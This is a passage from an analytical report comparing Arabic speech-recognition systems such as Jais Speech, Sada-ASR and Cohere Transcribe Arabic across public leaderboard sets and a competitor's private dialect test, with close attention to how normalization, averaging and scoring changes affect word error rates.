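In one of Sapirstein and colleagues' recordings, a Lebanese speaker says *bass haydi kānit madrase ktīr mnīḥa*, "but this was a very good school". Meta's SeamlessM4T-v2, set to MSA, transcribed this as *lākin hādhihi kānat madrasa jayyida jiddan*. The meaning is the same, but only "was" and "school" match, so four of the six words count as errors, for a WER of 67%. When set to Egyptian Arabic, the same model got one word wrong, for a WER of 17%.

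The models designed for MSA often made such replacements, which go well beyond writing كثير for كتير because they change the words themselves. Sapirstein and colleagues suggest that the models learned to translate as they transcribed from dialect recordings with MSA captions.

The MSA sentence about the school would be fine in the minutes of a meeting but wrong in a verbatim record. A lawyer who quoted it would attribute more formal words to a witness than the witness used. A linguist studying *ktīr*, or a journalist searching an archive for a remembered phrase, wouldn't find the words they were looking for.

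Replacement can also hide real mistakes. Another Lebanese speaker mentions two kinds of peaches (*darrāq* in Lebanese), from Bikfaya and Nabaa al-Safa. The MSA setting turned this into a fluent sentence about two kinds of bicycles (*darrājāt* in MSA), some of them "suitable for travel". In a third recording, a Jordanian asks, roughly, "Do you want me to cut off my livelihood with my own hand?" Whisper large-v3 transcribed this as a question about putting the livelihood in the other person's hands.

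WER counts both the accurate paraphrase and the invented bicycles as wrong words. Some testers also measure meaning. *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech* uses BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words in two texts and gives partial credit for related ones. Such a score should penalize the sentence about the school less, which makes it suitable for judging minutes but not court transcripts.

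### Before comparing two error rates

WERs measured on different recordings aren't directly comparable. Jais Speech has a WER of 22.85% in IFM's figures and 16.41% in EchoNova's test, but the model didn't improve between them. IFM averaged six public test sets, and EchoNova used its own recordings.

Error rates measured on the same test set may still not be comparable. On SADA, a collection of Saudi television speech, Cohere reports a WER of 37.47% for its Arabic model, while *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* reports 46.85% for the same model. The paper used different normalization and averaging from Cohere, and its decoding settings may have differed too. Scoring rules can also change, as those of the Open Universal Arabic ASR Leaderboard did in July 2026. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the normalization rules, the exact list of test clips and the decoding settings as parts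 of the experiment, and don't claim that one system is better when these differ. For Arabic, the reader also needs to know how numbers and foreign words are written in the reference transcripts, and whether the recognizers could follow the same conventions.

WER depends on how errors are averaged. Khaled and colleagues divide all the errors by all the reference words, so varieties with more hours of speech count for more. MSA, the easiest variety, makes up 41.6% of their audio. Jais Speech has a WER of 16.41% by this method, but 21.00% on the same transcripts if MSA and the eight dialects count equally. The second figure is a better guide for a company whose callers speak dialect. The Gemma study's main figures instead average the WER of individual clips, which gives a two-word answer as much weight as a long speech. On one set of long Saudi recordings, Cohere's model had a WER of 56.75%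 by this method and 52.69% when the study pooled all the words.

The origin of the reference transcripts also affects the scores. In the Gemma study, an annotator made references for 72 clips of Saudi call-centre audio by correcting machine drafts, but left 63 of the drafts unchanged. Cohere's model had produced 30 of those and a Deepgram recognizer the other 33. Cohere's model beat the study's own system by 14.78 points on the clips with Cohere's drafts, compared with 5.40 points on the clips with Deepgram's.

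## Results on six public test sets

IFM's average of 22.85% for Jais Speech comes from the six test sets of the Open Universal Arabic ASR Leaderboard, which researchers at the Saudi technology company Elm maintain on Hugging Face. The recordings and the scoring program are public, so outsiders can repeat the test.

### What the six sets contain

Wang, Alhmoud and Alqurishi (2024) introduced the ranking in *Open Universal Arabic ASR Leaderboard* with five test sets, all of which mix several dialects. They avoided single-dialect sets because, when a model does well on an MSA set and badly on an Egyptian one, the cause may be the recording conditions rather than the dialect. Elm added the sixth set, Casablanca, in January 2025.

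| Test set | Speech | Hours | Dialects | Gulf and Maghrebi speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SADA | Saudi television | 10.7 | 10 | Mostly Saudi, with some labelled Gulf; little or no Maghrebi |
| Common Voice 18 | Volunteers reading sentences aloud | 12.6 | 25 | Some North African; Gulf share unspecified |
| MASC clean | YouTube videos | 10.5 | 7 | Both occur in MASC; shares in this set unspecified |
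| MASC noisy | YouTube videos with poorer sound | 8.9 | 14 | Both occur in MASC; shares in this set unspecified |
| MGB-2 | News, talk shows and other broadcasts | 9.6 | Unspecified | Both, but most of the speech is MSA |
| Casablanca | Conversational speech | 7.7 | 8 | Emirati; Algerian, Moroccan and Mauritanian |

The figures for MASC noisy are uncertain. Wang and colleagues give 14 dialects and 8.9 hours, but Elm Research Center's *Open Universal Arabic ASR Leaderboard* page lists 8 dialects and 14.9 hours, so someone probably swapped the 8 and the 14.

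Casablanca is the best of the six test sets for judging Maghrebi speech, but only three of its eight dialects are Maghrebi. The others are Egyptian, Emirati, Jordanian, Palestinian and Yemeni. Audar's description of the set as Maghrebi or Moroccan is misleading, because a model could improve its Casablanca score substantially without getting any better at Moroccan Arabic.

SADA is the best test set for Saudi speech, and Wang and colleagues broke down its results by dialect. NVIDIA's model, the leading one at the time, had a WER of 19.23% on MSA, 36.34% on Najdi (central Saudi Arabia), 36.96% on Hijazi (the west), 40.97% on Egyptian and 48.23% on the speech labelled Gulf. Its WER also varied with background sound, from 37.83% on clean recordings to 47.30% on those with music and 49.21% on noisy ones. A good SADA score can therefore reflect robustness to noise as well as accuracy on the dialects.

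None of the sets is much use for testing whether Jais Speech keeps English and French words in Latin script. The scoring program counts mistakes in such words, but Wang and colleagues found very few English or French words in the recordings.

### Jais Speech against the systems IFM chose

Khaled and colleagues reproduce the results from IFM's model card. IFM ran Jais Speech and two commercial services, Speechmatics Melia 1 and ElevenLabs Scribe v2, and took the figures for five open models from the leaderboard. Cohere's model was the best of those five.

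| Test set | Jais Speech | Melia 1 | Scribe v2 | Cohere Transcribe Arabic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SADA | 30.85% | 34.74% | 33.96% | 37.47% |
| Common Voice 18 | 8.56% | 5.19% | 8.71% | 5.82% |
| MASC clean | 16.12% | 16.23% | 16.91% | 19.60% |
| MASC noisy | 25.44% | 25.89% | 27.15% | 27.07% |
| MGB-2 | 9.59% | 12.61% | 10.30% | 15.54% |
| Casablanca | 46.56% | 46.41% | 50.20% | 49.71% |
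| Average | 22.85% | 23.51% | 24.54% | 25.87% |

(Cohere's launch announcement has 15.54% for MASC clean, the same as its MGB-2 result. This looks like a misprint, because the average of 25.87% is correct only with the 19.60% on Cohere's model card.)

Jais Speech did better than Scribe v2 on all six sets and better than Cohere's model on all but Common Voice. The other four open models averaged between 28.32% and 34.47%.

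Jais Speech's lead over Melia 1 is much less secure, at 0.66 points on average. Jais Speech was better by 3.89 points on SADA and 3.02 on MGB-2, worse by 3.37 on Common Voice, and within half a point on the other three sets. Without SADA, the averages are nearly equal, at 21.25% for Jais Speech and 21.27% for Melia 1. A customer transcribing Saudi television or news broadcasts has some reason to prefer Jais Speech, but the average is little reason for other customers to prefer it.

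The averaging method also favours Jais Speech here. The leaderboard averages percentage points and counts each set equally, so differences on hard sets tend to matter more. Jais Speech made 65% more errors than Melia 1 on Common Voice and only 11% fewer on SADA, but both systems make so many errors on SADA that its lead there outweighed the Common Voice result.

Common Voice may deserve less weight. Its organizers reshuffle the training and test recordings with each release, so a model trained on an earlier release may have trained on some of the current test clips. Wang and colleagues mention this risk, though they doubt it changed their overall ranking. The set is also a poor guide to how well a model recognizes conversation. One small open model in the ranking, a fine-tuned version of Meta's HuBERT, has a lower WER than Jais Speech on Common Voice, at 8.01%, but Elm Research Center lists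 its WER on Casablanca as 76.53%.

SADA has a similar problem, because its developers also published training recordings. These feature the same kinds of programme as the test, and perhaps the same presenters. IFM hasn't said whether it trained Jais Speech on them, so the model's lead on SADA could come from training on similar recordings as well as from recognising Saudi dialects better.

Jais Speech got nearly half the words in Casablanca wrong by the leaderboard's count. Some of these errors are only spelling differences. Cohere's model had a WER of 49.71% but a CER of 20.66%, so many of its wrong words were close to the reference. A transcript with this many errors would still need heavy correction before anyone could quote from it. The Casablanca score is the only published result for Jais Speech that includes substantial Maghrebi speech, and it doesn't separate Moroccan from Emirati.

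### Is it the lowest error rate?

According to Gulf News, IFM and Inception42 claim that Jais Speech had a lower average WER and CER than every other system in their comparison, including commercial services. The figures support the claim about WER, since Jais Speech has the lowest average of the eight systems in IFM's comparison, two of which are commercial.

The claim about CER is harder to check because Khaled and colleagues reproduce only the WERs. Cohere's model has the lowest average CER of the five open models, at 11.80%, so IFM's claim implies that Jais Speech's is lower. A lead in WER doesn't guarantee one in CER. On SADA, Cohere's model beats Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR by 8 points in WER but has a higher CER (23.53% against 19.90%). Melia 1 is only 0.66 points behind Jais Speech in WER, so either could plausibly have the lower CER.

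The more important limitation is that IFM left out some systems. On 7 October, *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) presented a recognizer from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body also in Abu Dhabi. According to Khaled and colleagues, TII reported an average WER of 20.92% on the same six sets, 1.93 points lower than Jais Speech, but gave no results for the individual sets.

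Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages* says that Falcon-ASR has 1.6 billion parameters and transcribes MSA and Emirati, as well as English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Its low average is surprising given this narrower list of Arabic varieties, since the six sets include many other dialects. Results for each set would show whether it does well on Casablanca or offsets a weak score there with very good scores elsewhere.

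IFM may have finished its comparison before TII published. By 15 October, though, Jais Speech did not have the lowest published average, although a reader could take the announcement to mean that it did. The comparison also omits the current recognizers from Google and OpenAI, as well as Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2, which made fewer errors than Jais Speech in EchoNova's private test.

The leaderboard ranks open models, so it doesn't show which commercial service is best. Figures for commercial services therefore tend to come from their competitors, and they can differ widely. Khaled and colleagues cite an average of 40.05% for ElevenLabs Scribe, measured by the developers of a rival called Munsit. Audar lists 26.39% for what seems to be the same version. The gap of almost 14 points is too large to be chance, so the two developers probably used different clips, settings or scoring rules.

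### The best published averages

The best average has fallen quickly. NVIDIA's model led the original five-set ranking with 25.71%, which became 32.91% when Elm added Casablanca, although the model hadn't changed. An average over the first five sets therefore can't be compared with a later one over six. By November 2025, Meta's OmniASR had reduced the best six-set average to 28.32%. The main results since then are:

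| Date in 2026 | System | Average WER | Source of the figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 July | Cohere Transcribe Arabic | 25.87% | Leaderboard |
| 7 October | Falcon-ASR | 20.92% | TII |
| 10 October (date consulted) | Audar-ASR-V1-Turbo | 23.17% | Leaderboard |
| 13–14 October (date tested) | Sada-ASR | 17.17% | EchoNova |
| 15 October | Jais Speech | 22.85% | IFM |

Audar had the best entry on the leaderboard on 10 October. IFM's comparison leaves it out, but including it wouldn't have changed the claim, because Jais Speech is 0.32 points lower.

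Audar has published two other averages for the same model, 24.7% on the full sets and 23.60% on 100 clips from each. The second is close to the leaderboard's 23.17% only because large differences on individual sets happen to cancel out. On the small sample, the model's WER was 62.87% on Casablanca and 9.13% on MASC clean, compared with 47.02% and 16.73% on the leaderboard. The full test has 46,757 clips, so a sample of 600 can easily miss whole dialects or kinds of recording.

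Model size explains little of the progress. Lemura Labs reports that its *lemura-arabic-asr*, with about 115 million parameters, has an average WER of 25.08% using the leaderboard's code, slightly better than Cohere's 2-billion-parameter model. Most of its advantage comes from MASC clean, where its WER was 7.27%. On Casablanca, its WER was 58.24%, more than 8 points worse than Cohere's.

### The change in scoring in July 2026

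Elm revised the leaderboard's scoring program on 27 July 2026. According to Khaled and colleagues, the program now removes punctuation correctly, attaches a standalone و ("and") to the next word, and reduces repeated spaces to one.

The second of these repairs could affect many words. Some transcripts have a space after "and", so that وقال ("and he said") becomes و قال. If the reference had the space and the recognizer's output didn't, the old program counted one substitution and one deletion, which is two errors in two words. The new program joins the و to the next word before comparing the texts, so they match. The old program could also count a correct word as an error if a comma was left on the end of it.

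Elm didn't rescore the earlier entries. Cohere's figures date from 7 July, so they follow the old rules, as do those of the other four open models in IFM's comparison, which were already on the leaderboard by then. Sada-ASR's figures follow the new rules. IFM used the leaderboard's program for Jais Speech but didn't specify the version. Khaled and colleagues found no statement from TII or Audar that they had used the current rules.

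This problem should not affect the comparison of Jais Speech with Melia 1 and Scribe v2 if IFM scored all three with the same version of the program. Jais Speech's 3.02-point lead over Cohere's model is less certain, because part of it could come from more lenient scoring if IFM used the new version. Falcon-ASR's lead over Jais Speech is also uncertain, because TII and IFM may have used different versions.

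### Sada-ASR on MASC clean

Sada-ASR's WER of 5.35% on MASC clean is the result that most needs explaining. Jais Speech has 16.12%, and every other system for which Khaled and colleagues list a separate result on this set is above 16%. Sada-ASR also leads Jais Speech by a wide margin on MASC noisy, with 16.70% against 25.44%. The two MASC sets account for 57% of Sada-ASR's lead over Jais Speech in the total. The two systems are practically equal on MGB-2, at 9.56% and 9.59%.

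The new scoring program is one possible explanation, and the other results give it some support. The error rates of Jais Speech, Melia 1, Scribe v2 and Audar's model all fall between 16.12% and 16.91% on MASC clean, but they span almost 6 points on SADA and 3.5 on Common Voice. It would be odd for four developers to reach nearly the same accuracy on only one set, so a large share of the errors on MASC clean probably comes from something in its transcripts that affects all four systems, such as a space after "and" or leftover punctuation. If the new rules don't count those differences as errors, Jais Speech would also have a much lower error rate under them.

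But a model can score well on MASC clean without the new rules. Cohere's earlier general recognizer, released in March, had a WER of 8.66% there on 7 July, before the revision. It wasn't especially good at Arabic, with a WER of 60.11% on SADA. When Cohere retrained it for Arabic, its WER fell to 37.47% on SADA but rose to 19.60% on MASC clean. The March model probably wrote Arabic in much the same way as MASC's transcripts, perhaps because it had trained on them, and stopped doing so after retraining.

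Sada-ASR could have learned the same pattern. Khaled and colleagues say they used no part of the six test sets to train the model or to choose between versions of it. But they could still have used the training recordings that MASC's developers published alongside the test set, and the paper doesn't name the sources of its web audio.

Scoring the same transcripts with both versions of the program would be the easiest way to separate the two explanations. Anyone can do this for Jais Speech, because its weights are public. If its WER on MASC clean falls from about 16% to near 5%, the new rules explain most of Sada-ASR's advantage. If it barely changes, the advantage must come from the models. EchoNova could also score Sada-ASR's output under the old rules. A WER near 16% would suggest that the scoring explains the advantage, while one below 9% would suggest that Sada-ASR's output, like that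 of Cohere's March model, already followed the writing conventions of MASC's transcripts.

Neither test would distinguish better recognition from familiarity with MASC. To do that, someone would have to run both models on new YouTube recordings that people had transcribed without following MASC's conventions. If Sada-ASR's large lead disappeared on those recordings, its lead on MASC probably came from familiarity.

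Sada-ASR would still have ranked first if it had only matched Jais Speech on both MASC sets, with an average error rate of 20.43% compared with Falcon-ASR's 20.92%. But that margin is only half a point, and the new rules may also have lowered Sada-ASR's error rates on the other four sets.

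## Results on a competitor's private test of nine Arabic varieties

EchoNova, the maker of Sada-ASR, has also tested Jais Speech on recordings outside the six public sets. Khaled and colleagues at the company ran twelve recognizers on 120 hours of Arabic in October 2026 and published the results in November. EchoNova hadn't released the test set at that point, so the other developers had no access to its transcripts.

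The set has 53,597 clips from 14,686 recordings. About two fifths of the audio is MSA, and the rest is in eight dialects: Egyptian, five from the Gulf and two from the Levant. The clips last 8 seconds on average and never more than 30, so none of the systems had to split them. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results don't show how well Jais Speech performs on an hour-long meeting. Khaled and colleagues don't say what kind of speech the clips contain. They could be customer calls, which EchoNova's product answers, but they could equally come from broadcasts or web video.

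The team tested Jais Speech on 15 and 16 October, the day of its release and the day after, with the decoding settings from its model card and the language set to Arabic. It tested Speechmatics on the same two days and the other ten systems on 13 October. The team ran Jais Speech on batches of clips, which can occasionally change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. It did not measure this effect, which is probably small because batching is routine.

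### Fifth of twelve systems

The first WER column pools all the words, and the second gives each of the nine varieties equal weight.

| System | Access | WER | WER, varieties weighted equally | CER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sada-ASR | Part of EchoNova's voice agent | 11.69% | 15.52% | 4.76% |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | Online service | 13.51% | 16.96% | 6.37% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | Online service | 16.12% | 20.67% | 7.54% |
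| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Online service | 16.13% | 20.84% | 8.23% |
| **Jais Speech** | Open weights | 16.41% | 21.00% | 6.89% |
| OpenAI gpt-transcribe | Online service | 17.03% | 21.69% | 8.59% |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | Online service | 18.08% | 24.37% | 8.73% |
| Audar-ASR-V1-Turbo | Open weights | 20.86% | 25.17% | 9.97% |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | Open weights | 25.97% | 32.93% | 12.31% |
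| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | Open weights | 26.57% | 32.56% | 15.08% |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 streaming | Open weights | 28.11% | 36.35% | 11.43% |
| Cohere Transcribe Arabic | Open weights | 29.11% | 37.94% | 19.41% |

Jais Speech ranks fifth by either average of WER. It would have ranked fourth by the pooled average if Khaled and colleagues had left Gemini's repetition loops in the transcripts. It ranks third by CER, because Scribe v2 and Gemini got more characters wrong than Jais Speech did, despite getting slightly fewer words wrong.

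Three commercial services had a lower WER than Jais Speech on this test. The claim in Gulf News that Jais Speech had the lowest average error rates refers to IFM's own comparison, where Scribe v2 did worse than Jais Speech.

Jais Speech trails Scribe v2 by only 0.29 points. Khaled and colleagues published confidence intervals only for differences between Sada-ASR and Microsoft's system. They calculated these by repeatedly resampling whole recordings, because clips from one recording share a speaker and a microphone. The overall difference between those two systems is 1.83 points, with a 95% interval of 1.72 to 1.93. If the uncertainty about Jais Speech is similar, the gap between it and Scribe v2 is probably not due to chance, although a different choice of settings or recordings could easily reverse it.

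Jais Speech's lead over the other open models is much larger, at 4.45 points over Audar and more than 9 over the remaining four. It had the lowest WER and CER of the six on all nine varieties, and it returned almost no empty transcripts. This comparison with open models is the test's most useful result for an organization that has to keep its recordings on its own computers. However, the comparison leaves out some candidates, including Falcon-ASR, Meta's OmniASR and Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR.

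### Error rates by dialect

The last column gives Jais Speech's place among the twelve systems by WER.

| Variety | Hours | Jais Speech WER | Jais Speech CER | Microsoft WER | Scribe v2 WER | Place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSA | 49.8 | 7.83% | 3.21% | 6.99% | 7.80% | 6th |
| Egyptian | 20.2 | 16.55% | 6.67% | 13.26% | 15.19% | 5th |
| Kuwaiti | 5.0 | 19.84% | 7.20% | 14.83% | 18.24% | 6th |
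| Qatari | 5.0 | 20.32% | 9.65% | 17.02% | 21.72% | 3rd |
| Saudi | 10.0 | 21.06% | 8.57% | 16.93% | 21.36% | 5th |
| Omani | 4.8 | 22.65% | 11.15% | 20.37% | 23.05% | 4th |
| Emirati | 15.0 | 23.86% | 10.83% | 20.22% | 24.40% | 3rd |
| Syrian | 5.0 | 26.54% | 10.64% | 19.98% | 24.90% | 5th |
| Lebanese | 5.0 | 30.35% | 13.82% | 23.05% | 29.37% | 4th |

Jais Speech got about one word in thirteen wrong in MSA and three in ten in Lebanese. Its average word error rate over the eight dialects was 22.65%, which is 2.9 times its MSA rate. Khaled and colleagues calculated the same ratio as 2.99 for Sada-ASR and 2.61 for Microsoft's system.

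This ratio is a poor basis for choosing a recognizer. Whisper has the lowest ratio of the twelve systems, about 2.4, because it did badly on MSA as well as dialect, and it made more errors than Jais Speech on every variety. Sada-ASR has the highest ratio of the three systems above and also the lowest average dialect WER, at 16.76%. The difference in percentage points is a little more informative. Jais Speech's WER is 14.8 points higher on dialect than on MSA, compared with 11.2 points for both Sada-ASR and Microsoft's system.

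The rankings in the table also exaggerate some differences. On MSA, the third- through seventh-place systems are within 0.4 points of each other, so sixth place is practically a tie for third. On Saudi, the third and seventh systems are 0.7 points apart. Khaled and colleagues give confidence intervals of ±0.35 to ±0.75 points for the dialects with about five hours of audio, so a half-point difference between two systems on one of these dialects could be chance.

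Jais Speech did worse on Emirati, its developers' local dialect, than on any other Gulf dialect in the test. This doesn't count much against the model, because Emirati was the hardest Gulf dialect for ten of the twelve systems. Compared with its rivals, Jais Speech did well on Emirati, where only Sada-ASR and Microsoft's system made fewer errors, but it was weak on Kuwaiti. It trailed Microsoft's system most on Syrian and Lebanese, by 6.6 and 7.3 points.

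A customer might conclude from the table that Jais Speech understands Egyptians better than Syrians. Other recordings could give the opposite result. Liu and colleagues reproduce scores for two of the same systems on GigaSpeechBench, a public benchmark with about 20 hours of speech in each of five dialects:

| System and test | Egyptian WER | Saudi WER | Syrian WER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scribe v2, EchoNova's test | 15.19% | 21.36% | 24.90% |
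| Scribe v2, GigaSpeechBench | 44.44% | 33.33% | 14.73% |
| Whisper large-v3, EchoNova's test | 28.11% | 31.11% | 39.60% |
| Whisper large-v3, GigaSpeechBench | 69.78% | 32.79% | 19.12% |

Egyptian is the easiest of the three dialects in EchoNova's test and Syrian is the hardest, but in GigaSpeechBench their positions are reversed. The two tests normalize text differently, but that can't account for a change of 30 or 40 points. The speakers, topics, sound quality and amount of MSA in each set must matter more than the dialect label. No one has published results for Jais Speech on GigaSpeechBench, but there is no reason to think it would be an exception.

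### Why the rankings change

The ranking also changes in the Saudi column. Scribe v2 is almost 10 points better than Whisper on EchoNova's Saudi clips but half a point worse on GigaSpeechBench's. Two such changes affect how much a buyer can infer from the public averages.

Jais Speech beat Scribe v2 by 1.69 points on the six public sets in IFM's measurements, but Scribe v2 came out ahead in EchoNova's test, mostly because of the mix of dialects. The two systems are level on MSA. Jais Speech is better on Saudi, Emirati, Qatari and Omani, and Scribe v2 is better on Egyptian, Kuwaiti, Syrian and Lebanese. Egyptian makes up a sixth of the audio, and Scribe v2's lead of 1.36 points there accounts for most of the overall gap. A test with more Emirati and less Egyptian would have put Jais Speech ahead. IFM may also have run Scribe v2 with different settings from EchoNova's, but nobody has published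 a comparison of the settings.

The gap between Cohere's Arabic model and Whisper changed much more. On the public sets, Cohere reported that its model led Whisper, which averaged 36.86%, by 11 points. In EchoNova's test, Cohere's model came last, 2.54 points behind Whisper.

Cohere's model leads Whisper by 11 points in public results but did worse on this test. The dialect mix doesn't explain the reversal, because Cohere's model did worse on every variety except Egyptian. Repetition loops explain some of it, since the two systems were practically level before Khaled and colleagues cut the loops, but they don't explain why Cohere's public lead disappeared.

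Cohere's lead over Whisper seems to have disappeared on dialect. On MGB-2, the public set of mostly MSA broadcasts, Cohere's model was only 0.7 points better. On SADA, the Saudi television set, it was 18 points better, but on EchoNova's Saudi clips the two are level, at 31.32% and 31.11%. This may be because Cohere trained its model on SADA's published training recordings, but that is a guess, since EchoNova's test can't show what Cohere trained on.

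Decoding settings could also have hurt Cohere's model. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* reports that the model tends to loop on silence, so that study used a repetition penalty of 1.2 and blocked any repeated four-token sequence. Khaled and colleagues describe only greedy decoding with the language set to Arabic. Their cut to repeated text lowered the model's WER by just 0.01 points, so short phrases repeated more than ten times were not the main problem. The cut would have missed loops of longer phrases, or phrases repeated eight or nine times.

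Cohere's model has a CER of 19.41% in this test, two thirds of its WER, whereas on the public sets its CER was less than half its WER. A CER this high suggests that many words were missing, invented or written in another form, such as digits, rather than just misspelled. Khaled and colleagues published separate counts of insertions and deletions only for Sada-ASR and Microsoft's system, so it isn't possible to tell which of these errors Cohere's model made.

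In Cohere's own evaluation, native speakers compared transcripts from its model and Whisper, and preferred Cohere's in 95.8% of cases. This could be consistent with EchoNova's result if Cohere's model does well on most clips and fails completely on a few. A preference test counts each failure as one loss, while a single runaway transcript can add dozens of errors to the WER calculation. Scribe v2 showed this pattern in the Gemma study. On 61 clips from Saudi call-centre dialogues, its median WER was 25.0%, no worse than the other two systems', but its WER was 100% or more on 7 of the clips, which raised its average.

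That study also ranked 15 recognizers, not including Jais Speech, on the call-centre clips, and the order was different again. OpenAI's gpt-transcribe came first with 18.84%, although it was behind Jais Speech in EchoNova's test. Microsoft's system was third, Cohere's model eighth, Scribe v2 thirteenth and Whisper last. The sample is only 8.3 minutes long and comes from two recordings, so this ranking is weak evidence by itself. Still, with the safeguards against loops in place, Cohere's model was about 9 points ahead of Whisper, which is some reason to suspect that the Cohere model's last place in EchoNova's test reflects the settings or the recordings.

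Jais Speech might have similar weaknesses on recordings that neither IFM nor EchoNova chose. Microsoft's system did best across these comparisons, ranking near the top of both tests that included it.

### How far to trust a competitor's test

Khaled and colleagues acknowledge a conflict of interest, because they work for the company whose product ranked first and they ran every system themselves. They also went beyond what marketing would require by dating their measurements, keeping every system's raw output, devoting a section to Sada-ASR's loss on Lebanese, and reporting that more than half of its lead over Microsoft's system disappears on clips without numbers or English words.

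The 4.72-point gap between Sada-ASR and Jais Speech is the least reliable part of the results, because Sada-ASR had advantages on this test. Its training transcripts follow EchoNova's conventions, such as writing numbers as words. The test's dialect mix also resembles that of Sada-ASR's training audio, which is just under half MSA and about a fifth Egyptian.

The separation between training and test data may not have been strict enough either. Khaled and colleagues state that they used none of the test clips to train Sada-ASR, but they don't state that they excluded other clips from the same recordings, which would have the same speakers and background sound. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, excluded from training every web channel they used for testing. If EchoNova used other parts of the test recordings for training, Sada-ASR's error rate on speakers it wasn't trained on would be higher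 than 11.69%.

None of the other eleven systems had these advantages, so their order is more credible. EchoNova also had less to gain from whether Jais Speech came fourth or sixth. It had some reason to make a free rival from the same country look bad, but it used IFM's recommended settings, and Jais Speech did better than any other open model in the test. Formatting may have changed a few rankings. For instance, Speechmatics writes numbers as digits, so some of Jais Speech's lead over it may be due to formatting rather than more accurate recognition.

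EchoNova has released about 20 hours of the test, with reference transcripts and its scoring code. The 8,925 clips make up a sixth of the audio in each variety. The licence allows research and evaluation but not commercial use of the audio. Since the Jais Speech weights are also public, a researcher could run the model on these clips and check whether its WER is near 16%. They could also measure how much of the error rate comes from digits and Latin script.

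The released part is too small to settle every comparison. It has a sixth of the data, so the margin of error is about two and a half times as wide, roughly as large as the gap between Jais Speech and Scribe v2. It includes only 363 Lebanese clips, about 50 minutes of audio. The released clips are most useful now, because IFM published the weights of Jais Speech while the test was still private, whereas future models may train on them.

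### Other outside tests and the Maghreb

EchoNova's test has no speech from the Maghreb, Iraq, Sudan or Yemen. It therefore provides evidence for the Gulf and Egyptian parts of the coverage that The National describes, but not for the rest of North Africa. No other outside test of Jais Speech, on any dialect, appears to have come out by early December 2026.

Results for other recognizers are a reason for caution. Liu and colleagues list WERs from 44.22% to 78.26% for 15 outside systems on the 20 hours of Algerian in GigaSpeechBench. Twelve of the 15 did worse on Algerian than on any of the other four dialects. Scribe v2, which is close to Jais Speech in EchoNova's test, had a WER of 50.43% on Algerian. Because the rankings vary so much, that figure only roughly indicates how Jais Speech might do.

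The same study also makes it harder to interpret Jais Speech's WER of 46.56% on Casablanca, the public set with the most Maghrebi speech. When Liu and colleagues scored the Algerian and Egyptian parts separately, every model they ran did worse on Algerian, by 10 to 39 points. Jais Speech could therefore get well over half the Algerian words wrong and still have the average that IFM reports.

Recordings suitable for a proper test may soon be available, as Ghahroodi and colleagues plan to release their benchmark under a permissive licence, with the audio, the scripts and each system's transcripts. It has 3.8 hours of Algerian, Libyan, Moroccan and Tunisian speech, as well as Sudanese, Iraqi and Yemeni speech, so it covers all the regions missing from EchoNova's test. Whisper large-v3 would be a convenient baseline, because it has a WER of 50.0% on the Maghrebi part and Jais Speech beat it by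 about 10 points in EchoNova's test. The benchmark is too small to separate two systems a point or two apart, but it would show whether Jais Speech performs very badly on Tunisian.
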